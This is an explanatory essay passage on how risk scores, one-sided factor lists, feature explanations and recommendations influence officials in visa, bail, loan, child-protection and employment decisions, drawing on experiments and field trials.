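*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) gives three possible reasons for the shortfall. Unlisted causes may not come to mind (availability), readers may be unsure what belongs under "other" (ambiguity), or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The distinction matters to a designer because the remedies differ. A note that says "this list contains adverse factors only" addresses misplaced trust in the list, but does little for an official who doesn't think of the favourable facts.

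### How itemising adds weight

The split branch in the fault tree is an example of a more general pattern, for which Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). Their idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the rule as

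P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Here A is the hypothesis a person is judging, B is the alternative, and s is the support for each, meaning how strongly the evidence seems to favour it as described. According to the theory, spelling out what a description includes usually raises its support. The support for the itemised description lies between the support for the short description and the sum of the supports for its parts.

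Suppose the hypothesis that there is some ground for refusing a visa has a support of 1, and the hypothesis that there is no ground has a support of 4. The judged probability of a ground for refusal is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Suppose the screen then lists the possible grounds: the applicant might stay on to work, move in with the brother, run out of money, or fail on some other ground. If these have supports of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is at most 1.6, and the judged probability rises to as much as 1.6/5.6, or 29%, although the official has learned nothing new about the applicant. If the screen also listed the ways the visit could go well, and their support grew in the same proportion, from 4 to 6.4, the judged probability would return to 20%.

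Koehler and colleagues add a refinement that makes one-sided lists look worse. When people judge one possibility against everything else, they give the unlisted alternatives only a fraction w of the support those alternatives would get if listed one by one, and

w = 1 − b × s(A), with b greater than 0.

People consider the alternatives less carefully when the case for one option is stronger. One experiment asked 115 people how likely it was that a student majored in each of four social sciences, given one course the student had taken. The four answers should add up to 100%, but all but seven people gave answers that added up to more. The excess was larger for courses such as statistics, which fit all four subjects. By the same logic, an official who reads a persuasive list of reasons for refusal may search the rest of the file less carefully than one who reads a weak list.

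Professionals make the same error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors a case of abdominal pain. Half of the doctors judged the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half had a list that named three more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

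The same work includes a test on decisions, in which medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. The description said that many diagnoses were possible. When it named only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. A visa screen that names four possible kinds of immigration abuse could plausibly lead officials to make further checks too, though visa officers may be more used to such lists than students are to rare diseases.

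The effect disappears when there are only two possible outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some students for the probability that a heart patient would survive a hospital stay and others for the probability that he would die. Their average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Naming one outcome instead of the other barely changed the judgement, which fits the finding of Zottola and colleagues that choosing between success and failure wording made no difference in pretrial courts. On this account, a designer should worry less about which outcome the screen names than about how finely it divides each side.

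Itemising can also lower the judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing unusual examples did this, while listing typical ones had no effect. In an example from *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment*, people judge death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "a disease". Presumably the odd examples narrow what people have in mind. In three more recent studies, *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that breaking travel emissions into their components raised people's estimates, but only when they gave the estimates as percentages. The breakdown did not directly change whether people switched from the plane to the train.

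In experiments by Sloman, Fernbach and Darlow, people given one weak argument for a prediction believed it less than people given no argument (Brown University, 2011). For example, reading about a $250 tax credit for hybrid cars could make people less convinced that such cars would become common enough to cut emissions. They probably concentrated on the weak reason and stopped thinking of better ones. A designer who adds a weak point such as "has a return ticket" to the favourable column, only to make both columns equally long, could therefore hurt the applicant.

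Support theory is thus a poor guide to how far a particular list will move a particular official. It also concerns the ways an event can happen, whereas many reasons on a screen, such as an earlier refusal, are evidence. Extending the theory to evidence is reasonable, but these experiments with doctors and students did not test that extension.

### Choosing and rejecting

Some psychologists have argued that even a complete list is not neutral, because which half of it officials rely on depends on the question they have to answer. According to Eldar Shafir's account of reason-based choice, people look for reasons that justify the action they have been asked to take, so they look for strengths when asked to choose an option and weaknesses when asked to reject one. An option with many of both could therefore be chosen more often and rejected more often than one with few of either.

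Shafir's best-known example, from 1993, asks people to imagine serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A has average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B has an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travels a lot for work, has minor health problems and leads an extremely active social life. Of those asked which parent should be awarded custody, 64% chose Parent B. Of those asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% also chose Parent B. The two shares add up to 119%, whereas consistent answers would give 100%.

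The visa applicant with three strong points on each side resembles Parent B. If Shafir is right, the question "Are there grounds to refuse?" hurts this applicant's chances and "Are there grounds to grant?" improves them, even when the screen shows all six facts.

Later replications mostly failed to reproduce the finding. Many Labs 2 (2018), a large collaboration that repeated well-known experiments across many countries, gave the custody problem to thousands of people. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the result as a small effect in the opposite direction. Shafir objected that the project had tried only one of eight problems and had not varied the order of the parents. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, ran all eight, varied the order, and recruited 1,026 people online. Parent B's shares were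 54.3% and 47.5%, or 101.8% in total. The 1993 results held for two problems about lotteries, four problems showed no effect, and two showed the opposite effect. Averaged over all eight, the effect was d = −0.01, compared with between 0.3 and 0.4 in the original data. Here d measures a difference in standard deviations.

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the words had changed in meaning. The test needs one parent whose attributes are all neutral. They asked people to rate the old attributes from −5 to 5. Average working hours, a reasonable rapport and a stable social life all scored as clearly positive, so Parent A was no longer neutral. They then used the ratings to choose attributes for two new versions. In one, with 552 participants, 71% awarded custody to the mixed parent and 57% denied it to the same parent, a total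 of 128%. The total in the other version was 119%.

This reply is better than the usual complaint that times have changed, because Shafir and Cheek measured the change and then ran preregistered experiments based on it. They also mention that response errors contribute to such results, as when someone asked whom to deny custody to names the preferred parent by mistake. Such errors are unlikely to fully explain the 128% total. If 71% of the denial group also preferred the mixed parent, about two-thirds of the group would have had to make this mistake to produce the 57%.

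But on the reply's account, the effect needs attributes tuned to the year of the study, so it is of limited use to a software designer, who cannot choose applicants' attributes. Chandrashekar and colleagues also found support for a rival account by Douglas Wedell, called accentuation, in which people feel a greater need to justify choosing than rejecting, and so give every difference between the options more weight when they choose. Being asked to choose should therefore help the mixed option when it is the better one overall and hurt it when it is the worse one. Answers across seven of the problems followed this pattern. Shafir and Cheek doubt that the old materials can show much about either theory, though they accept that accentuation plays some part.

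The findings that have held up are fairly modest. Choosing and rejecting are not always exact opposites, and researchers can build cases in which most people pick the option with more strengths and more weaknesses, both when asked which to choose and when asked which to reject. Nobody can yet predict whether the question "grounds to refuse?" will hurt a given applicant. The experiments also compared two options side by side, while a visa officer usually judges one applicant against a standard. The objection to one-sided lists doesn't depend on these findings, because an official who sees only the adverse factors lacks the favorable ones, whatever the question at the top of the screen.

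### Instruments that record only risks

Some tools are one-sided by design, such as the HCR-20, a guide of twenty risk factors that clinicians use to assess the risk of violence. Others also cover strengths. The SAPROF lists protective factors, such as work and a supportive network, and clinicians use it alongside a risk instrument. In the START, clinicians rate each of twenty items twice, once as a strength and once as a vulnerability, so they can record a patient's family as both a support and a source of trouble.

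A list of risk factors is less one-sided than it looks if it also records which ones are absent. Suppose 10% of visitors who leave on time have an earlier visa refusal, against 20% of those who overstay. A refusal then halves the odds that an applicant will leave on time, as in the visa file, while having none multiplies them by only 90/80, or 1.125. But the absence of ten independent risk factors like this one multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which raises an applicant's chance of leaving on time from 80% to 93%. A screen that shows only the risk factors it finds leaves out this evidence. New York's release assessment partly keeps it, since a judge who sees that a defendant has 22 of 25 points left can tell that few deductions applied.

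A blank field on a list of risks can show that a visa applicant has no history of overstaying. But a spouse and children at home are a positive reason to return, and a form without a field for family ties can't record them.

Adding strengths creates a different problem when the screen also shows a risk score, because the official may count the same facts twice. Suppose a model has used all six facts in the visa file and correctly reports an 80% chance of leaving on time. If the screen lists the three strengths below the score and the official treats them as further evidence, the official multiplies the odds by 12 a second time and arrives at 98%. If it lists the three adverse factors instead, the same mistake gives 25%. A list beside a score therefore needs a label showing whether the score already includes the facts listed. The official should adjust the score for strengths the model did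 not use, such as a letter from an employer, but can't do this correctly if the screen doesn't distinguish them from the strengths it did use.

There is only indirect evidence on whether including strengths in a report changes what officials decide, which is a separate question from whether strengths predict behaviour. The experiments by Brenner and colleagues suggest that strengths would matter most in evenly balanced cases, but the participants were students reading legal arguments. The former jurors studied by Batastini and colleagues overestimated the risk when they heard only a treatment plan. A treatment plan can easily read as a list of what is wrong with someone, so it is no substitute for an account of strengths. The pretrial professionals studied by Zottola and colleagues applied the risk level selectively. If officials gave credit for strengths in the same way, adding strengths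 could widen a racial disparity, so an agency that tests a strengths section should check its effect for each group separately.

### Explanations that argue for their own answer

Many AI tools explain a prediction by listing the features that contributed most to it. LIME, a common method, uses a simple weighted sum to approximate how a complicated model behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. Some features in the sum count for the prediction and others count against it. The designer can show both kinds or only those that count for it.

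When tools show only the reasons that agree with their recommendations, officials in two offices can think they disagree about an applicant when their offices differ only in how much risk they accept. For example, two offices might use the same model, which gives our applicant an 80% chance of leaving on time. One office has set its tool to recommend a visa above 75%, the other above 85%. The first tool recommends a grant and lists the job, the family and the earlier trips. The second recommends refusal and lists the brother, the earlier refusal and the bank balance. An official who reasoned from the list alone would put the chance at 98% in the first office and 25% in the second.

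*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2024) compares this kind of explanation to an argument in court. It cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people did everyday tasks with help from an AI, such as judging whether a review was positive or negative. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People followed the AI more often in both cases, as one would expect if an explanation works as advocacy. The models of 2021 are out of date, but the result is about how readers respond to explanations, and a better model could well write more persuasive arguments for its mistakes.

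Later results are mixed. Reingold and colleagues also describe maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, published a year after the work by Bansal's team, in which explanations reduced over-reliance. This is probably because an explanation of a maze shows a path, which anyone can trace to see whether it reaches the exit. An official can't verify the reasoning behind a visa refusal this way, because confirming that the applicant's brother overstayed does not show that the applicant will.

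Reingold and colleagues then ran their own experiment on a task where people cannot check the explanations. They asked 178 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a model that was wrong about 8 of the 20 reviews. Some people saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw highlighted words supporting it. The researchers expected the highlighting to increase agreement with the wrong predictions but report no increase, though with about 45 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one. They found less over-reliance when the screen also showed a second model's argument for the opposite answer, which made the display two-sided.

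So it is not settled that a one-sided explanation is worse than a bare recommendation. The participants in the hotel study were also members of the public with little at stake. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that when officials cannot verify the answer from the explanation, a list of supporting reasons gives them little protection against a wrong recommendation and can make their decisions worse.

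### When an adverse-only list is defensible

There are good reasons to build screens that show only adverse factors, the simplest being that some legal requirements can't be outweighed. Under the Canadian visitor rules, for example, an applicant has to meet every condition on a list, and a good job does not make up for a missing passport. A tool that reports only missing documents therefore leaves out nothing that the official could lawfully weigh against them.

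This defence covers conditions that are either met or not met. Whether the visitor will leave on time is also a condition, but the official has to weigh evidence to decide it. A list that puts "weak ties to home country" next to "passport expired" gives only the evidence against the visitor, in a format where officials have learned to treat each item as sufficient grounds for refusal.

A second defence is that officials have limited time. Most applicants in the invented example leave on time, so an official who grants when the estimated chance of this is above 60% would grant a typical application without reading further. A favourable fact would only raise the estimate, so only an adverse fact could change that decision. The brother's overstay alone lowers the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%, and turns a grant into a refusal. It makes sense for software to look for such facts first, which is the best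 argument for warning flags like those that Chinook can show to Canadian visa officers.

The same arithmetic shows the limits of this defence. At 57%, the favourable facts can change the decision. The job alone brings the odds back to 4 to 1, which is enough for a grant. An adverse-only list is therefore a sensible way to decide which files need a closer look, but a poor basis for refusing one. By the same reasoning, software for an agency that refuses most applicants should look for favourable facts first.

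Agencies can also argue that another stage supplies the other side. Courts do not expect a prosecutor's summary to be balanced, because they also hear a defence lawyer. Similarly, an applicant's own letter may set out everything in the applicant's favour. The argument is serious, but the experiments by Brenner and colleagues limit it. Their readers knew that another side existed and that other people had read it, but still leaned towards the side they had seen. The decision-maker has to receive the other side before deciding, in a form that takes no more effort to read. If the adverse factors are on the first screen and the applicant's letter is in the ninth attachment, the letter takes more effort to read and does not meet that standard.

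## How a risk score changes the weight given to other aims

An accurate risk score can still change a decision by changing how much weight an official gives to risk. A list that leaves out the favourable facts has a different effect, which is to distort the official's estimate of the risk. Judges who decide on bail have to weigh the risk that a defendant will miss court against the defendant's liberty, and officials who hand out public loans have to weigh the risk of default against the applicant's need. If the screen shows a number only for the risk, they may start to care more about it.

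### Estimate and weight

Suppose a judge who is deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial adds up the considerations like this:

S = w × r − (v₁ × h₁ + v₂ × h₂ + …)

Here r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the defendant will miss court, and w is the weight the judge gives to a missed court date. Each h is a harm that detention would cause, such as the loss of liberty or of a job, and each v is the weight the judge gives to that harm. The judge detains the defendant if S is above zero. Real judges don't do this sum, but it separates the estimate r from the weight w, and a risk score could change either.

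Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. In this example, w is 1 and the harms of detention total 0.35 (0.25 for liberty and 0.10 for the job). The software then displays the correct risk, 20%, and the judge believes it.

| | Estimate r | Weight w | w × r | Harms of detention | S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | Release |
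| Score changes only the estimate | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 | Release |
| Score also doubles the weight on risk | 20% | 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.05 | Detain |

In the last row, the judge has a better and lower estimate of the risk than before, but detains someone who would otherwise have gone home. Doubling w has the same effect as halving the weight on every harm. It also lowers the risk above which the judge detains such a defendant from 35% to 17.5%.

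A change in the weight judges give to risk is harder to call a mistake than a wrong estimate of risk, because an agency can compare estimates with what defendants later do but has no such check on how much risk ought to count. The change might even bring a judge who used to neglect risk closer to what the law intends. Still, a score's accuracy is not a reason to give risk more weight. If an agency buys a tool for its accuracy and judges then give risk more weight, the agency has unintentionally changed its policy.

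Comparing decisions made with and without a risk score cannot show whether the score changed the weight people gave to risk or only their estimate of it. In one experiment, 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. The judges may have given risk more weight, or they may just have come to think the poor defendant was more dangerous.

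### Bail and home loans

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) describe that experiment and report one they designed to tell the two explanations apart. They analysed the answers of 2,140 people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. About half considered whether to detain or release defendants. The rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which are meant for people on low incomes who cannot get affordable loans from banks. In each setting, some participants also saw a model's prediction of the risk, given in steps of ten percentage points and without a recommended action.

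Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants only predict risk and the other three-quarters only make decisions, because asking deciders to predict risk first would have made them think about it whether or not they saw a score. They used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant as an estimate of the risk that the deciders perceived. They matched deciders who saw the score with predictors who saw it, and the other deciders with predictors who did not. If the score changes only people's estimates of risk, deciders who saw it and deciders who did not should treat cases with the same perceived risk alike.

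Each ten-point rise in a defendant's perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the risk score and by 2.39 with it. The score made detention 6.3 percentage points less likely at a perceived risk of 30% and 8.7 points more likely at 60%. In the loan setting, the score made participants more cautious at every level of risk, roughly doubling the odds of rejection. At a perceived risk of 30%, they rejected 8.7% of applicants without the score and 18.8% with it.

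| | Bail, without score | Bail, with score | Loans, without score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Perceived risk at which either decision is equally likely | 46% | 45% | 69% | 52% |

(The last row is a calculation from the coefficients that Green and Chen publish.)

The loan results show that better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. The score made participants' risk estimates more accurate and much lower, which should have helped applicants. In a simulation based on participants' behaviour, the rejection rate would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only those estimates. When Green and Chen also included the change in how participants responded to risk, the rate was 23.2%, because the extra caution offset the whole benefit.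 Participants did not seem to notice that they had become more cautious, since those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

In the bail simulation, the changed response to risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Detention fell by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. Following perceived risk more closely makes detention less likely for people who seem low-risk and more likely for people who seem high-risk. Participants rated the Black defendants as riskier on average, so these defendants benefited less. Green and Chen point out that measured risk partly reflects past discrimination.

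The bail result has a less alarming reading than the one Green and Chen give. As the table shows, the level of risk at which a typical participant was equally likely to detain or release hardly changed, so participants seem to have kept much the same threshold and applied it more consistently. One possible reason is that the score made them agree about the risk. Suppose everyone detains above 45%, and the average estimate for some defendant is 55%. Without a score, individual estimates might run from 30% to 80%, so many people would release the defendant. With a score, nearly everyone would say about 55% and detain. Decisions would then follow average perceived risk more closely, although nobody's weights had changed. Green and Chen say their data rule out rival explanations such as greater confidence in the estimates, but agreement between people is not quite the same as confidence. The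 wider racial gap would follow on either reading.

More agreement cannot explain the loan result, because the threshold itself fell a long way. But the people who predicted risk could earn a bonus for accuracy and the people who decided could not, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the reassuring scores. If so, their perceived risk fell less than the predictors' did, and the analysis would wrongly count the difference as caution. The loan setting still provides the best evidence that a score can change the weight given to risk, but the true effect may be smaller than a doubling of the odds.

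### From the neediest household to the best result

An experiment on homelessness services handled this problem better by giving everyone the same information when they chose. Online participants decided which of two households should get transitional housing, which offers a stable home and support for an extended period, and which should go to an emergency shelter. For each kind of accommodation, a model trained on records from St. Louis predicted whether each household's chance of needing help again within two years was low, medium or high.

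There are at least two defensible ways to choose which household gets housing. One is to help the household that would be worst off in a shelter, and the other is to help the household that would do best in the housing. In the final task, all participants saw only the predictions, but some had already seen such predictions in earlier tasks. Among participants who followed one principle consistently, 82 of the 126 with earlier exposure chose by best result. Of the 35 without it, 12 chose by best result and 23 by greatest need. Different estimates are unlikely to explain this difference, since everyone saw the same predictions. The earlier exposure seems to have changed what participants were trying to achieve.

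These predictions described danger, as a risk score does, but they led people to give less priority to the households in most danger and more to those with the best prospects. Anyone designing a screen therefore can't assume that a prediction will always make people more protective or more severe. A prediction draws attention to an outcome, and people then have to decide what to do about it.

An earlier task compared household descriptions alone with descriptions plus predictions. With descriptions alone, participants who later favoured need picked the household with the better expected result 4.4 times out of ten, and those who later favoured results picked it 4.1 times. When predictions were added, the need group picked it 2.7 times and the results group 6.8 times. Each person became more consistent, and the two groups' choices diverged. Two caseworkers with the same files might disagree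 more after their agency installs a score, because each can act on their own principle more precisely. The researchers could not say how much of the change in this task came from better information and how much from framing.

A change of priorities affects more decisions when predictions are given on a finer scale. In the St. Louis records, the two principles lead to different choices of household in 1.5% of randomly drawn pairs when the predictions come in three grades, and in 33.5% when they are raw probabilities.

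All these participants were members of the public. In *Decision-Support Systems at the Frontline*, Petersen ran a preregistered survey experiment with 772 social caseworkers from 39 Danish unemployment agencies. Input from a decision-support system changed how the caseworkers assessed clients and how they would treat them, and the effects depended on whether the case was simple or complex. Professional experience evidently does not make officials immune to such input. But since the caseworkers' assessments also changed, they may have treated clients differently because of new estimates, without changing the weight they gave to other aims.

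Petersen also found that the system's input usually made caseworkers less certain of their own assessments, even when it agreed with them. In contrast, the students who read one side of a legal dispute became slightly overconfident. Caseworkers who doubt their assessments could reread the file or rely more on the score.

### Child-protection teams

Child-protection agencies in the United States have to choose which reported families to investigate. If they miss a child in danger, the child may die, but a needless investigation is intrusive and often stigmatising. If a risk score makes officials more cautious about missing danger, they will probably investigate more families, especially those with high scores.

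In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a risk score in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers could see the score for some families and not for others. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The model relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the workers knew about.

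The teams did not investigate more families overall or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. An earlier draft reported that the link between score and investigation weakened slightly. The latest version attributes this weakening to 544 children whose meetings never used the tool, and excludes them.

Children nevertheless seem to have been safer. Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, and an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time for injuries (p = 0.068) and 5% for the index (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. The improvement is plausible, and a second trial would be worth running.

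The teams' notes may partly explain how the score could help if nobody followed it. With the score available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" and "prior" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about how the new allegation fitted into it. In the weighted sum, this would mean a better estimate of danger, based on more of the relevant facts. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had a lower harm index afterwards when the score had been available, by 0.06 standard deviations, which again suggests better estimates. But nobody asked the workers how much danger they thought each child was in, so the trial can't show whether they also gave danger more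 weight.

The racial gap narrowed with the tool in Colorado, whereas it widened in the bail simulation. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were comparable. The size of the change is very uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The two results are compatible. In the bail simulation, participants rated Black defendants as riskier, so following risk more closely widened the gap. In Colorado, the gap was among children whom the model rated as low-risk, so attention to low scores would narrow it.

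For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that covered 207 referrals, some of which had a risk score. Caseworkers took notice of very high and very low scores and dismissed the ones in between. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted the team's view, caseworkers usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old history or could not account for the family already having a social worker.

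Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. A score of 16 led one team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. A score of 20 led another team to forward an allegation of sexual abuse, which it had meant to screen out because the child already had an open referral. Both changes were towards intervention, as one would expect if a score makes people more cautious, but two cases are very few. Across the referrals, scores and decisions were not significantly associated.

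Teams in both Colorado studies talked about the 1–20 score and ignored the percentages on the same screen. The score is far from proportional to the risk. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of foster care and a score of 20 meant 48%. A worker who assumed that a score of 15 meant three-quarters of the risk at 20 would have greatly overestimated it.

A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), reports that a score made officials more lenient. It covered a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation let teams see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score led to fewer investigations of low-risk referrals and no increase for high-risk ones. On this account, a low score reassured officials that they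 could leave a family alone. The effect faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers planned to compare morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived, but later say that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. They therefore can't show that morning and afternoon teams behaved alike before the launch. Afterward, morning teams sent 48% of referrals for investigation and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk was the same. The main tables also use only 6,845 of about 130,000 records. Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool in the trial by Grimon and Mills, which is a reason to want an independent study, though it doesn't discredit this one.

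In the study, the display gave each score a colour, from green to red. Referrals just above the boundary between orange ("high") and red ("very high") were investigated more often than those just below it, although their predicted risk was almost the same. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, and crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced investigations, so the colours had at most a patchy effect.

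### Job seekers in Fribourg

The employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg gave caseworkers a forecast of how many days each new job seeker would stay unemployed, hoping they would spend more effort on people at risk of long unemployment. The forecast shifted caseworkers' priorities in the opposite direction. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers from 2013 and 2014. Each caseworker saw the forecast for a random half of their clients.

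According to the trial's registry entry, Arni (2026), *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, the screen showed the forecast next to the caseworker's own, with a "barometer" and a sentence that graded the risk of long unemployment from low to high. Caseworkers responded by giving more attention to clients predicted to find work quickly. They were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with clients whose forecast was 90 days or less. These clients left unemployment sooner, and their later earnings were no lower.

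New estimates probably explain little of this, because caseworkers' own forecasts moved only modestly in response to the tool. However, the researchers had follow-up forecasts for only 37% of the cases, and collected them about three months later. A simple preference for easy cases does not explain it either, because when caseworkers saw no forecast, they did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work soon.

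Arni and Körtner propose that caseworkers were avoiding blame. In their model, a supervisor tolerates unemployment up to some multiple k of the forecast p. A caseworker who expects a client to need b days must then shorten that time by a fraction

1 − kp/b

to stay within the limit. Let k be 1.5. A 60-day forecast sets a limit of 90 days. A caseworker who expects 100 days has to shorten the search by only 10%, so another meeting is well worth the effort. One who expects 300 days would have to shorten it by 70% and may give up. A 200-day forecast sets a limit of 300 days, which a caseworker who expects 220 will meet without doing anything extra. The model thus predicts most extra effort where the tool and the caseworker both expect a short search, and this is where Arni and Körtner found the largest effect.

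If the researchers are right, the forecast led caseworkers to give weight to their own wish not to look bad, which no agency would list among its aims. But the evidence for blame is indirect, because the researchers inferred it from the pattern of meetings and did not observe supervisors blaming anyone. Meetings were also the only one of four caseworker behaviours that changed much, and the researchers did not register the trial until 2026, so there was no public plan to stop them from choosing the most striking result.

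Officials rearranged their work around very poor forecasts. The forecasts explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses.

### Why the laboratory and the agencies disagree

The findings disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Green and Chen estimated how strongly decisions followed perceived risk. The child-protection studies measured how strongly decisions followed the score, which does not account for the allegation. A team could ignore the score and still worry more about danger, and these studies would not detect this.

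Whether people are professionals or lay people only partly explains how they respond to a risk score. The judges in the sentencing experiment and the caseworkers in Denmark and Fribourg were all professionals, and all reacted to predictions. Green and Chen also cite research in which financial professionals were more loss-averse than lay people. Child-protection workers may have resisted the score because they knew things it left out, rather than because experience generally protects people from framing.

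The other information people could see may matter more. The bail profiles gave each defendant's age, sex, race, alleged offence, arrests, convictions and missed hearings. They did not show whether the defendant had a job or children to lose. Participants had read about the harms of detention in a tutorial, but those harms looked the same for every defendant, so the cases differed almost only in risk. The Colorado teams, by contrast, had a detailed allegation and a family history. They also opened the score late, and in Douglas County only after reaching a first view, so it could have an effect only by changing their minds.

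When a group decides, someone can object that a score is out of date or irrelevant. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the tool improved equity more in larger teams. Colleagues can also make a score harder to ignore. One team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". A similar fear may have motivated the caseworkers in Fribourg.

Training probably helped in the Colorado trial, where workers practised on examples in which the score should not decide the case, such as a child with a long history but a new allegation that falls short of the legal definition of abuse. But training can't be the whole explanation, because the laboratory participants had to pass a comprehension test, while some Douglas County caseworkers admitted after three hours of compulsory training that they had not read the materials. Both Colorado studies varied only whether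 teams could see the score, so they can't separate the effects of training, teamwork and the rest of the screen.

Agencies also differ in whether caution in one case limits what they can do in others. The county in the Colorado trial investigated about 30% of referrals and could not visit every family, so sending an investigator to one family meant not sending one to another. Greater caution could change which families the teams chose but could hardly increase the total. Participants in the loan experiment, however, could reject as many applicants as they liked. A visa officer can usually refuse one more applicant without having to admit another, so in that respect a visa office is more like the loan experiment than the Colorado trial.

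## Recommendations, and options the tool cannot recommend

A recommendation depends on a cut-off as well as a prediction, so two visa offices using the same model with different cut-offs could get opposite recommendations for the same applicant. The designer also decides which actions the tool can propose. A visa tool might propose only "refuse" or "refer to a senior officer", although the law also lets the official grant the visa.

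The loan experiment suggested that a score alone can make people more cautious. The effect of adding a recommendation is harder to measure because agencies often introduce the two together.

### How a proposed action could change a decision

A recommendation may simply give an official information. Suppose a visa tool recommends "grant" whenever the predicted risk of overstaying is below 25%. An official who knows this rule can infer the range of the score from the recommendation, but learns nothing more about the applicant if they have already seen the score.

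A recommendation may also serve as a default, an action people take unless they have a reason to do something else. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who is reluctant to depart from the recommendation, such as a judge who hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment. Some of that reluctance can come from the effort required, such as having to type a reason.

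The recommendation may instead protect officials from blame. If the visitor overstays, an official who followed the tool can share the blame with whoever set the cut-off, but an official who overrode it cannot. This protection matters only when a decision could go wrong in a way that other people would notice, and nobody notices when an official wrongly refuses a visitor who would have gone home on time.

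Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, puts the idea of cover into a simple model of bail. A judge chooses between money bail, which the defendant may be unable to pay, and release without it. The judge sets money bail if

p × M > q × D.

In this model, p is the chance that the defendant, released without money bail, will miss court or be rearrested, and M is the damage that would do to the judge's reputation. The chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail is q, and D is the damage that would do to the judge's reputation. With invented values of 1 for M, 0.5 for q and 0.3 for D, the judge sets money bail whenever p is above 15%. If a lenient recommendation lets the judge share the blame, and M falls to 0.6, the threshold rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk is then released without money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk has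 not changed.

If the recommendation only repeats what the judge already knows, it changes nothing in the formula, so it should not change the decision. Albright tested this prediction in Kentucky.

### Kentucky's lenient recommendation

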